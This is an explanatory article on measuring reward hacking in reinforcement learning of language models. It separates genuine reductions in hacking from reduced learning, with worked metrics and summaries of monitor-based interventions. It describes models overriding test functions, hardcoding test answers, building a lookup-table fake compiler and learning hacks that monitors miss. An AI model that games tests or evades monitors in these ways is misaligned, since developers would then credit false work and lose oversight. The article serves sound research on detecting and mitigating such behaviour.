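# Telling reduced reward hacking from reduced task learning

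## How learning less can look like hacking less

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, some procedure scores it, and an update to the model's weights makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, mainly to improve them at work a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Reward hacking is a common failure of this training in which the model gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. Researchers have tried to make it rarer through changes to training, called interventions, such as penalties, filters and altered prompts. A drop in the rate of hacking can be a misleading measure of an intervention's success, because a model that learns less from its training also learns fewer hacks.

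### How training comes to reward a hack

At each training step the model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, receives a batch of tasks and samples several responses to each. Each sampled response is a rollout, and a scoring program gives every rollout a number, the reward. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, what counts is how a rollout did against the other rollouts for the same task. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, write this comparison, the advantage of rollout i, as

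A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the rollout's total reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. A setting called the learning rate fixes how large a change each update makes. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and that task teaches the model nothing.

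The reward used in training is called a proxy reward because it only stands in for what the developer wants. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a number game, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit two files, one with its expression and one with the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 if the expression equals the target and uses each number exactly once. A response hacks when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The model's task performance is its average true reward over many tasks, and its hack rate is the share of its responses that hack.

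A loophole is the flaw that makes a hack possible. *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026) distinguishes scoring rules that reward the wrong thing from training environments with bugs or missing restrictions, but concedes that the boundary is fuzzy.

### A coding environment with one loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built an environment simple enough to show the whole problem. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model's success rate on these problems before training was 20%. A response earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and another 3.0 if the code passes all the unit tests, which run it on known inputs and check the outputs, so a correct solution earns 3.5.

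According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The model isn't told that it may write this function itself, but nothing prevents it. If the response defines run_tests(), that definition replaces the environment's checker. A version that does nothing raises no error, so the environment gives the full 3.5 points even if the code doesn't solve the problem. Wong and colleagues also saw subtler versions, such as test functions that print results instead of checking them.

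Each run lasts 400 steps, and each step samples 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems, for a total of 102,400 rollouts per run. The model answers without writing out its reasoning first. When a model finds the hack depends largely on chance, so Wong and colleagues repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, which change the order of the problems, among other things. With the loophole open and no intervention (the unmitigated run), hacking became the dominant behavior under all ten seeds.

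The advantage formula helps explain why. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3 of the 16 rollouts for a problem are correct and the other 13 merely compile. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about 2. On a harder problem that no rollout solves, the model would learn nothing if all 16 rollouts got the same reward of 0.5, but if a single rollout hacks, it gets an advantage of nearly 4. A rare hack on a hard problem is therefore reinforced more strongly than a correct solution to an easier one.

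### The limiting case

Suppose we tried to prevent hacking in this environment by setting the learning rate to zero. The weights would never change, so the model at step 400 would be the same as the model at step 0, which almost never writes its own run_tests(). Hacking would take over in none of the ten seeds, compared with all ten without the intervention. The model would also learn no programming, but the intervention would look like a complete success if we measured only the hack rate. Wong and colleagues would reject it because they require an intervention to reduce hacking while task performance still improves over training.

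A learning rate of zero is the extreme end of a continuous scale, and real experiments fall at various points along it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) repeatedly trained the same starting model on LeetCode problems with the same run_tests() loophole. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of problems was enough to shift the onset considerably. They based some of the orders on how often the starting model hacked each problem, but the learning rate and the number of rollouts contain no information about hacking.

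In one of Deng and colleagues' recipes, cutting the learning rate by somewhat more than half may have been enough to produce what looks like prevention. They built a simulator to predict the onset of hacking, and compared its predictions with those from a handful of real runs. For the recipe with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, where the default is 7 × 10⁻⁵, both methods had an error of exactly zero. Onsets normally vary from run to run, so this would be an odd coincidence. It makes sense if hacking never took over in those runs, because Deng and colleagues assign the last step of training as the onset in such cases. They do not state this explanation, which is inferred from a table of errors.

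### Three routes to a falsely good result

At least three things can produce a low hack rate without a real change in the model's readiness to hack, and each leaves different evidence.

**The policy learns less overall.** Some interventions keep the model close to where it started. The standard tool is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists limits on this kind of drift among the main families of mitigation, so the confound is built into a whole family of methods. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger KL penalty lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. It also didn't help against hacking, because training was already lowering the share of hacks and the penalty undid that. Staying close to the starting model helps only if that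 model has a better mix of hacks and honest solutions than training would reach. Qwen3-4B produced almost no hacks at the start, so interventions that keep it close to that point would look impressive.

**The policy never samples the hack.** Training can only reinforce behavior that appears in the rollouts. If each response has probability p of being a hack, the chance of at least one hack in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were one in 100,000, a run of 102,400 rollouts would have a 64% chance of containing a hack. An intervention that only made the hack ten times rarer at the start of training would reduce that chance to 10%. In a ten-seed experiment, we would expect about six runs to sample the hack without the intervention and about one with it, even though the hack would still earn as much reward once found.

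A model may learn its task well and avoid hacking only because it is unlikely to try a hack, so good task performance doesn't show that it would resist hacking. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on their number game, two learned to hack and the other six improved at the actual task. They then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 example solutions, of which 1.2% happened to contain hacks, and repeated the training. Two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, now reached hack rates of 80 to 90%, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. The two Qwen models had not hacked earlier because they were unlikely to try it, even though the reward already favored hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

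**The policy moves along the same path more slowly.** Let h(t) be the hack rate of the unmitigated run at step t. An intervention that slows all learning by a factor c gives a hack rate of h(t/c). Suppose, for illustration, that hacking takes over at step 100 without the intervention and that c is 5. With the intervention, it will take over at step 500, so an experiment that ends at step 400 will show no hacking. The model would still learn the hack with more training, unlike one that a strong KL penalty keeps near its starting point.

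In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), two versions of a penalty based on the model's internal activity kept hacking low for roughly the first 300 steps. With further training, one version failed in all three seeds and the other in one of three. Someone who stopped the experiment at step 300 could easily have reported that the penalties prevented hacking. The late failures do not necessarily mean that the penalties had slowed learning in general, since the detectors behind them also stopped recognising hacks as training went on.

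Hacking can also dip temporarily without any intervention. In a very similar coding environment, Wu and Tang found that two other small models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps but mostly failed. The models went back to honest attempts from about step 10 to step 25, then returned to hacking with a method that worked. At step 20, the hacking would have seemed to be going away on its own.

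The same intervention can have a real effect on hacking and also act through several of these routes. Screening, for instance, targets hacking by dropping suspicious rollouts from the update. But as Wong and colleagues point out, this also shrinks the effective batch, so the model has less to learn from at each step.

### What depends on the difference

Anyone choosing an intervention needs to know which of the three routes produced the result, because each has different limits. If the model simply learned less, stopping training early would have given the same benefit without the intervention. If it never sampled the hack, the protection may vanish with more rollouts per problem, a new prompt or a model that explores differently. If it learned more slowly, the protection lasts only until someone trains for longer. Developers make all of these changes in pursuit of a more capable model. The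 technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that looked up published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair, which raised their scores without improving their performance. The developers responded by adding training data, preparing the environments and screening them adversarially, and running audits throughout training. These measures take work, and a research result that came from reduced learning is a poor guide to where that work should go.

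In the number game, ranking interventions by hack rate alone would have put a prompt that destroyed the model's ability to do the task above penalties that preserved it. Khalifa and colleagues tried several interventions on their most susceptible model, and all of them pushed hacking below 20%. Prompts that forbade tampering with the tests did so faster than penalties. But true reward fell to zero under the stricter of the two prompts and settled near 40% under the milder one, while with penalties it recovered and kept rising.

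A real reduction in hacking can also lower task performance, so a loss of performance does not by itself prove that the hacking result is spurious. The reward arithmetic of the LeetCode environment shows how this can happen. When hacking usually begins, the model solves about 35% of its problems, so an honest attempt earns 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.55 points on average, while a successful hack earns 3.5. With a monitor that labels 90% of responses correctly, makes its errors at random, and subtracts 3 points from every response it flags, Wong and colleagues calculate that a hack earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. The reward now favors honest work. But the monitor also penalizes a tenth of the honest attempts, including correct ones, which adds noise to the signal from which the model learns to program. Lower task performance under such a monitor would be a side effect of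 a real reduction in hacking. Wong and colleagues report that none of their interventions fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

Good task performance doesn't prove that a mitigation prevented hacking, because a model may learn its task fully without ever finding the hack. Outperforming the unmitigated run is also weak evidence that a model learned its task, because hacking tends to displace honest work. Khalifa and colleagues saw some models abandon correct solutions as they took up the hack. A run that learned very little can therefore have both a lower hack rate and better task performance than the unmitigated run.

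## Counting hacks and measuring task performance separately

To find out whether an intervention reduced hacking or only learning, we need to measure the two separately, and the reward curve of a training run can't do this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis of training with automatic checkers, divides responses into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones. If p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H the probability of a hack, the expected reward is

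p = p_G + p_H

when every accepted response earns one point. The reward therefore depends only on how many responses the checker accepts, and p can rise at the same time as the hacked share, p_H / p. Suppose, as an invented example, that correct responses fall from 30% to 25% while hacks rise from 5% to 40%. The reward goes up from 0.35 to 0.65, although the model now solves fewer tasks.

### Five outcomes in the coding environment

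Wong and colleagues sort responses in their LeetCode environment into five outcomes, based on whether the response defines run_tests(), whether its solution passes that version of the function, and whether the solution passes the real tests.

| Outcome | Defines run_tests() | Passes its own version | Passes the real tests | Reward if the code compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | – | Yes | 3.5 |
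| Correct with attempted hack | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Hack | Yes | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Failed hack attempt | Yes | No | Not considered | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | No | – | No | 0.5 |

Three of the outcomes earn the full reward, so training reinforces all three equally. Only one counts as a hack. Counting only that one is reasonable for measuring how often the model gets credit for a wrong solution, but it can hide how the model learns to get that credit.

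Wong and colleagues ran into this problem when they used perfect labels to drop every hack from the update. Hacking still took over in four of ten seeds. In their example run, most of the remaining responses were either failed hack attempts or correct solutions that included an attempted hack. The correct ones still earned 3.5 points, so the model kept learning to write run_tests(), and nothing in training discouraged this.

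Failed attempts are also worth counting because hacking takes some skill. A model that has learned little may have a low hack rate because its frequent attempts rarely succeed, like the small models that Wu and Tang observed in their first few steps.

### Why the loophole must be closed

When a model hacks a task, we can't tell from its response whether it could have solved the task. If a model hacks 60% of its tasks and solves another 20%, its success rate without the hack could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. An intervention that only stops the hacking might therefore appear to have taught the model to program.

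Wong and colleagues avoid this by disabling the loophole when they measure performance after training. They count the responses that pass all the real tests, within the time and memory limits, on 238 problems kept out of training. They also change the name of the test function during evaluation, choosing from eleven alternatives such as verify_answer, to check that the model hasn't just learned to write a function called run_tests() every time.

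The same principle applies outside programming. In a second environment, the model answers medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis, and it can earn partial reward by agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Wong and colleagues measure task performance on medical questions with no suggested diagnosis.

In their third environment, the performance measure isn't independent of the hack. The model writes short biographies, and the training reward scores detail, factual correctness and quality, with double weight on detail, which the model can obtain by inventing facts. The performance score weights the three equally. Training without an intervention raised this score from 0.96 to 1.46, even though the share of claims supported by Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%. The best intervention with a language model as judge suppressed the hacking, and 32% of claims had support, but the performance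 score was only 1.25. Anyone looking only at that score would conclude that the intervention had reduced the model's ability. The share of supported claims is a better guide, though a model could raise that too by making fewer and safer claims.

A fall in the ordinary score can also exaggerate the damage an intervention does. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied models that reach correct answers to science questions by guessing or searching instead of deriving them. This is a failure of evaluation rather than training, but the measurement problem is the same. When the researchers gave three strong models increasingly strict instructions against such shortcuts, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the apparent loss therefore came from answers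 the models had never properly derived. The remaining 3.4 points were a real loss, because the models sometimes declined to answer questions they could have solved.

### What to divide the hacks by

When Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on ordinary programming problems, they showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They calculated the hack rate as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and they argue against using all responses as the denominator. In their view, a solution that fails the visible tests carries no information about hacking, because it has neither solved the task nor obtained the reward by cheating. If such solutions were included, a model that failed every test would have a hack rate of zero. By their measure, training on the number game raised the hack rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 4% to 41% on HumanEval, a standard set of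 programming problems.

Consider three invented models that each give 1,000 responses, one per task. Model A comes from an unmitigated run. Model B has learned less, so it produces a quarter as many correct solutions and a quarter as many hacks as A. Model C is more capable than A. The three possible hack rates are as follows, where G is the number of correct responses, H the number of hacks and N the total number of responses.

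| Model | Correct (G) | Hacks (H) | All responses, H / N | Rewarded responses, H / (G + H) | Unsolved tasks, H / (N − G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 600 | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 50 | 150 | 15% | 75% | 16% |
| C | 800 | 150 | 15% | 16% | 75% |

Dividing the number of hacks by all responses makes B and C appear to have improved by the same amount. Dividing by rewarded responses corrects this for B, since three quarters of its rewards still come from hacking, the same share as A's, but it makes C look far better than A. Dividing by unsolved tasks shows that C hacks three quarters of the tasks it doesn't solve, the same share as A, but it makes B look far better than A.

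Unlike B, which hacks less because it is worse at everything, C hacks less because it solves more tasks and so has fewer occasions to hack. This improvement is welcome in practice, because C's users receive fewer false solutions, but it isn't evidence that C would behave differently from A on a task it can't solve.

No single denominator detects both errors. Even all three together would miss the case where the learning rate is zero, because the hack rate then stays near zero whichever one we divide by.

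Each of the narrower denominators also has a weakness. Counting only rewarded responses leaves out hacks that don't work, which can be a large part of the total. In *EvilGenie* (2026), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld describe three cases in which a coding agent wrote the expected answers to some tests directly into its program. At least two of the three programs still failed the visible tests. Counting only unsolved tasks treats every hacked task as one the model couldn't solve, when it may have been able to solve some of them. Measuring performance with the loophole closed helps to separate the hacked tasks the model could have solved from those it couldn't.

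A model's hacking rate can be measured over all its answers or only over those credited as correct, and the choice can change which of two models appears to hack more. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, GPT-5.2 used shortcuts in 35.7% of all its answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 22.7%. Among answers credited as correct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the higher rate, at 23.9% compared with 19.0% for GPT-5.2. These figures are probably too low, because the detector found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified.

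An unstated denominator can make published rates impossible to compare. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests 5% of the time on a set of its own tasks. Gabor and colleagues found that 4.2% of all the model's submissions in their own results passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, or 8.7% of the submissions that passed the visible tests. They couldn't tell which figure to compare with Anthropic's. About a third of the submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one were honest solutions with a fault that the visible tests had missed, not hacks.

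The simplest remedy is to publish the count for every outcome, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, also recommends that researchers state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and that they test whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed.

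### Do more capable models hack less?

The error with model C is easy to make because hacking tends to increase with difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the difficulty of three puzzle games in five steps, for example by adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. For most of the five models and most of the games, the hack rate rose with every step. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 2.2% of answers to easy problems but 37.4% of answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Fewer problems are difficult for a more capable model, so its hack rate on a fixed set can fall even if it responds to difficulty in the same way.

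For the same reason, dividing by the number of unsolved tasks isn't a completely fair comparison. The tasks a strong model leaves unsolved are harder on average than those a weak model leaves unsolved. If C hacks 75% of a harder set and A hacks 75% of an easier one, C may be less inclined to hack on tasks of equal difficulty. To find out, we would have to compare both models on one set of tasks that neither can solve.

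EvilGenie comes close to such a test. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and gave agents a folder containing the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the program that runs the tests. The agents could read and edit everything. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests accept only one of several valid answers, so an honest solution to one of these problems may well fail.

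OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, legitimately solved 77% of the 145 unambiguous problems, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, solved 42%. Codex hardcoded test answers once and Claude Code did so three times, so Claude Code's hardcoding rate over all problems was three times as high. But Claude Code also left more problems unsolved, 84 compared with 33 for Codex. As a share of unsolved problems, the hardcoding rates were nearly equal, at 3.6% for Claude Code and 3.0% for Codex. With only four cases in total, we can't conclude much from either comparison.

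On the nine ambiguous problems, where honest work was unlikely to pass, Codex hardcoded answers on four and Claude Code on three. Codex had almost never hardcoded when it could succeed honestly. Nine problems is a small sample, and hardcoding an arbitrary but valid answer is arguably less serious than faking a solution, but we would expect model C to behave this way.

Some differences between the agents remain even with a better denominator. Claude Code also submitted 30 heuristic solutions (36% of its unsolved problems), while Codex submitted one (3%). These solutions handle many of the test cases without solving the general problem. Gabor and colleagues classify them as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking, so the definition of a hack matters more here than the denominator.

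They later tested ten models with the same tools. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking declined as the solve rate rose, but they found no significant trend over time across all developers. They also warn that the decline may result from using a fixed benchmark, with hacking "pushed to harder tasks" that the benchmark doesn't contain.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure hacking without labeling individual responses. Their 30 tasks range from a program that reads a data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the same features, as a real user would. The hacking gap is

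Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test the share of hidden tests passed.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, passed fewer of the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was also larger for bigger tasks. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only a modest part of the variation.

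Zhao and colleagues conclude that less capable models tend to hack more, but the gap Δ alone doesn't show this. When s_val is close to 1 for every model, Δ is close to 1 − s_test, which is the failure rate on the hidden tests. A less capable model will therefore have a larger gap even if it never tries to cheat. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together, such as a database that could join tables and group rows but couldn't do both in one query.

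Their most striking exploit was a C compiler that looked up stored results instead of compiling. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests. The 97-point gap between visible and hidden scores identifies the fake. But an agent that failed every test would have a gap of zero, so it would appear to hack less than the genuine compiler, which had a gap of 10 points.

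One of their experiments helps to distinguish work the agent wouldn't do from work it couldn't do. They added tests of combined features to the visible set, which partly closed the loophole. On the database task the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do much of the missing work but had no reason to. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the combinations were too difficult in those cases.

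### Counting a collapsed run as a hacking run

Wong and colleagues also need a rule for whole runs, because they report the share of ten seeds in which hacking took over. They count a model as hacking at a given step if more of its responses exploit the loophole than solve the task. This is the same as checking whether hacks make up more than 50% of rewarded responses. Models A and B would count as hacking, and C would not.

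That condition alone would fail for a model that produces almost no rewarded responses of either kind. Wong and colleagues therefore also count a run as hacking if its correctness falls below half the starting model's rate. They put this threshold at roughly 6%, which implies that about 12% of single responses were correct before training. The 20% starting figure for the training problems is pass@16, normally the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

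Such collapses occurred in 12 of their 670 training runs, usually under a monitor that subtracted points for suspicious responses. When the monitor penalized most of the responses to a problem, a useless answer that it didn't flag could score higher than an honest but incorrect one that it flagged. One model submitted a function that only returned its input and received 0.45 points, because the code compiled and the monitor gave it a very low suspicion score. Training then reinforced such answers until the model stopped solving problems. Wong and colleagues count this with hacking because they regard it as a way of evading the monitor.

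Measuring task performance separately from hacks prevents a serious mistake. With the heaviest penalty tested, which was scaled to the monitor's suspicion, 40% of runs collapsed. Counting only hacks would have made those runs look like successes, even though the model had lost most of its ability to program.

But the rule also combines failures with different causes. Two of the 12 collapses happened when Wong and colleagues rewarded the model for each test passed instead of only for passing all of them. In both, the responses grew until they reached the length limit. One of these runs had no loophole to exploit, so its collapse was a failure of training, not a hack. A developer would also need separate counts of hacking and collapse, rather than one combined percentage, to tell whether a penalty was too weak to stop the hack or so strong that it destroyed learning.

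The threshold detects only a large loss of ability. A run that fell from 12% to 7% correct without hacking would pass, and so would a run that learned nothing.

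## Choosing the runs to compare against

After training under one of the monitors that Wong and colleagues tested, their model solved 12.7% of the held-out programming problems. To tell whether the model learned anything, we also need reference runs that measure how many problems it solves before training and how many it solves after training on the same problems without a loophole.

### Four reference runs

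| Run | Loophole | Intervention | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | Ability and hacking before training |
| Unmitigated run | Open | No | Whether hacking takes over when nothing prevents it |
| No-loophole run | Closed | No | How much the model can learn from these tasks |
| Intervention without a loophole | Closed | Yes | What the intervention costs when there is no hack to prevent |

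The starting model is the baseline for both hacking and task performance. In *Steering RL Training*, their first account of the coding environment, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) found that Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses before training, so almost all the hacking they saw later came from training. In their medical environment, the model sometimes agreed with patients' wrong suggestions even before training, so an intervention there can succeed without bringing that rate to zero.

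The unmitigated run shows whether there was any hacking to prevent, and it has to use the same training problems as the run with the intervention. Wong and colleagues trained one probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment. They tested it only on a training set that included easier problems, which reduce hacking on their own. The fair comparison for this probe is therefore an unmitigated run on that same set. All ten runs on the standard problems hacked, so comparing against them would overstate how much hacking the probe prevented.

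The no-loophole run should differ from the unmitigated run only in the loophole. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, designed a comparison of this kind for programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Both sets of runs used the same tasks, seeds and amount of compute, and Zhang registered the plan in advance. In the coding environment, closing the loophole also changed the prompt, which no longer mentioned an evaluation function. In the biography environment, the prompts stay the same, and the only change is that detail counts once in the reward instead of twice.

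Researchers often leave out the fourth run, which applies the intervention with no loophole present, but it helps explain a poor result. Suppose a model solves 12% of problems before training, 22% after the no-loophole run, and 14% after training with the loophole open and a monitor in place. If the model reaches 21% with the same monitor and the loophole closed, the monitor itself does little harm, and most of the loss comes from hacks that got past it and displaced honest work. If the model reaches only 14% in that run too, the monitor is preventing it from learning to program, and a low hack rate would be suspect.

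A monitor can interfere a great deal even when there is no hacking. In one run by Wong and colleagues, a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60% of responses at the start of training. The model never began to hack, so every flag was a false alarm.

A check that takes less compute is to apply the monitor to the rollouts of the no-loophole run without letting it affect training. Wu and Tang did something similar with the internal score behind their intervention, Advantage Modification. The score rose along with hacking when the model could rewrite the tests, but showed no trend over training when the model couldn't. This suggests that ordinary learning doesn't raise the score, but this kind of check can't show how the penalty would affect training.

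### The share of learning kept

With three of these runs we can express how much of the available learning survived an intervention:

K = (P_I − P_S) / (P_N − P_S)

P_I is task performance after training with the intervention, P_S is the starting model's performance, and P_N is performance after the no-loophole run. K, the share of learning kept, is 1 if the model learned as much as it would have without a loophole, 0 if it learned nothing, and negative if it got worse during training. If the learning rate is zero, K is 0, however low the hack rate is.

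All three scores must come from the same test problems, with the loophole closed and successes counted the same way. This is easy to get wrong in the coding environment, where the starting score is 20% with 16 attempts per problem but about 12% for single responses. One of the runs described below ended at 19.4%, a gain of more than seven points over the single-response starting score, but it would look like a loss if compared with the 20%.

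The ratio becomes unstable when the no-loophole run barely improves on the starting model, because the denominator is then close to zero. If e_I, e_N and e_S are the standard errors of the three scores, and the errors are independent, the standard error of K is approximately

√(e_I² + K²e_N² + (1 − K)²e_S²) / (P_N − P_S)

Suppose the score is 12% at the start of training, 22% after the run without the loophole and 17% after the run with the intervention, each with a standard error of one percentage point. Then K, the intervention run's gain as a share of the no-loophole run's gain, is 50%, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. If the two runs instead reach only 14% and 13%, K is still 50%, but its standard error is 61 points, so the result is compatible with the intervention having kept all of the learning or none of it.

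When the gain is this small, the three scores are more informative than their ratio. Choosing tasks with room for improvement is a better solution. Wong and colleagues require that performance in a good test environment can still rise when the loophole is closed.

K can also exceed 1, because the no-loophole run is a reference point and not an upper limit on what training can achieve. K did exceed 1 in the first round of monitor experiments.

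### Penalizing or dropping the flagged rollouts

In that first round, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained each setup with three seeds for 200 steps. A monitor checked every rollout. In some runs, a flagged rollout lost 3 points, the amount it would earn for passing the tests. In others, they dropped flagged rollouts from the update. The monitors were perfect labels, the same labels with deliberate errors added, a probe trained on hacks, and a language model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5).

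An intervention counted as successful if the model hacked no more than a model trained without the loophole and performed at least as well, allowing for statistical uncertainty. This is a good standard because a model that learned nothing would fail the performance condition. Models trained with the loophole and no intervention hacked in about 79% of their responses on the test problems, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

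With perfect labels, both methods met the standard. The penalty reduced hacking to about zero and dropping reduced it to 0.9%. Both sets of models solved more problems than the no-loophole models, so K was greater than 1. This is surprising for the penalty, because subtracting 3 points from a hack leaves 0.5, the same reward as any wrong solution that compiles. The rewards are therefore almost the same as with the loophole closed, and we would expect K to be close to 1.

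The researchers suggested that the no-loophole models might also be trying to override some evaluation function, or that hacking goes along with poor reasoning in general. The different prompt or chance could also be the cause. Their significance test averaged the three seeds for each problem, then compared the methods problem by problem. It therefore gives strong evidence that these particular models differed, but weaker evidence that another three seeds would give the same result.

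With imperfect monitors, penalizing rollouts prevented hacking more often than dropping them, but dropping preserved more of the learning. Hacking exceeded 20% in four of the runs that dropped rollouts and in one that penalized them. This is partly because a penalized hack has a negative advantage whenever the other rollouts for the problem earn more on average, so training discourages it, while the reward of a dropped hack doesn't affect the policy. At equal monitor accuracy, performance was 2.3 points higher with dropping (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

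In the later experiments, Wong and colleagues still applied the KL penalty to dropped rollouts, to keep that part of training comparable. The pull toward the starting model therefore stays at full strength while the model learns from fewer rollouts. When a monitor flags many honest responses, this alone could lower both hacking and task performance.

### What changed with ten seeds

Three runs without hacking are weak evidence. If the true chance of hacking were as high as 63% per run, three clean runs would still occur one time in twenty. For ten clean runs to be that unlikely, the chance per run need only be 26%. For the November 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues used ten seeds and doubled the training to 400 steps. They also used monitors with less prior knowledge of the hack. The standard probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy, and the judge, Qwen3 235B, received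 a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole.

The results were much worse. With simple penalties from either monitor, hacking took over in most runs, as the policies learned to write hacks that the monitors missed. Policies trained with the judge performed only slightly better than the starting model, and those trained with the probe performed slightly worse. These runs combined frequent hacking with little task learning, so a low share of learning kept does not always come with a low hack rate. Here the hacking itself probably caused the low share.

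After training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, the model solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% with the less capable Qwen3 235B, and it also hacked less. The two judges had been almost equally accurate on a fixed set of responses before training, at 85.2% for GLM 5.1 and 85.7% for Qwen3 235B, so that test would not have shown which was the better choice.

If the starting model solved 12% of these problems, the gains were 7.4 points with GLM 5.1 and 0.7 points with Qwen3 235B. Wong and colleagues give the no-loophole score for this environment only in a chart, so the table shows the share of learning kept for three assumed values of that score.

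| Assumed no-loophole score | K with Qwen3 235B | K with GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 93% |
| 22% | 7% | 74% |
| 24% | 6% | 62% |

The runs with Qwen3 235B kept less than a tenth of the available learning under all three assumptions. The share for GLM 5.1 is much less certain. Both shares have the same denominator, though, so the GLM 5.1 share is about ten times as large in every row. This factor depends heavily on the starting score. If the starting model solved 11.5% of the problems instead of 12%, the two gains would be 7.9 and 1.2 points, and the factor would fall to between six and seven.

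The difference between the judges is good evidence that GLM 5.1 did not reduce hacking only by slowing the model's learning. If it had, performance should have been lower than with Qwen3 235B, but it was considerably higher. Wong and colleagues caution that they would need to test more judges to be sure of the pattern.

Wong and colleagues' evidence on the strength of the penalty is harder to interpret. They measured how large the monitor's penalties were relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Fewer runs hacked where the penalties were relatively larger (a correlation of −0.65). But larger penalties also make the reward for correct solutions a smaller share of the signal, so the same correlation would appear if the penalties only made the task harder to learn. They count collapsed runs as hacking, which keeps the most extreme learning failures from being mistaken for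 reduced hacking, but not the runs that lost only part of their learning.

Claims about these interventions became more cautious over time. A 2026 conference abstract, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, still describes the best of them as comparable in performance to training without a loophole. In another, Wong and colleagues wrote that better monitor design reduced hacking across seeds from 70–100% to 0%. In the November paper, they claim that only some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and that none fully removed it without some loss of performance.

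### Medical advice and biographies

To test their conclusions in the other two environments, Wong and colleagues combined several changes. They lowered the monitor's threshold to catch more hacks and replaced some of the hard training examples with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge or, for the probe, dropped rollouts instead of penalizing them.

In the medical environment, the simple probe did not reduce hacking. The improved probe lowered it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of the no-loophole run, while performance fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge lowered hacking by 23.2 points with no loss of performance, which is hard to reconcile with the general statement that every method had some drawback.

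The published score differences compare each intervention with the unmitigated run. We can't tell from a loss of 1.2 points how much learning the intervention kept, because the unmitigated model may have learned more or less medicine than the no-loophole model. The easier examples complicate the comparison further. Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment with each change removed in turn, and every change contributed something in the medical environment.

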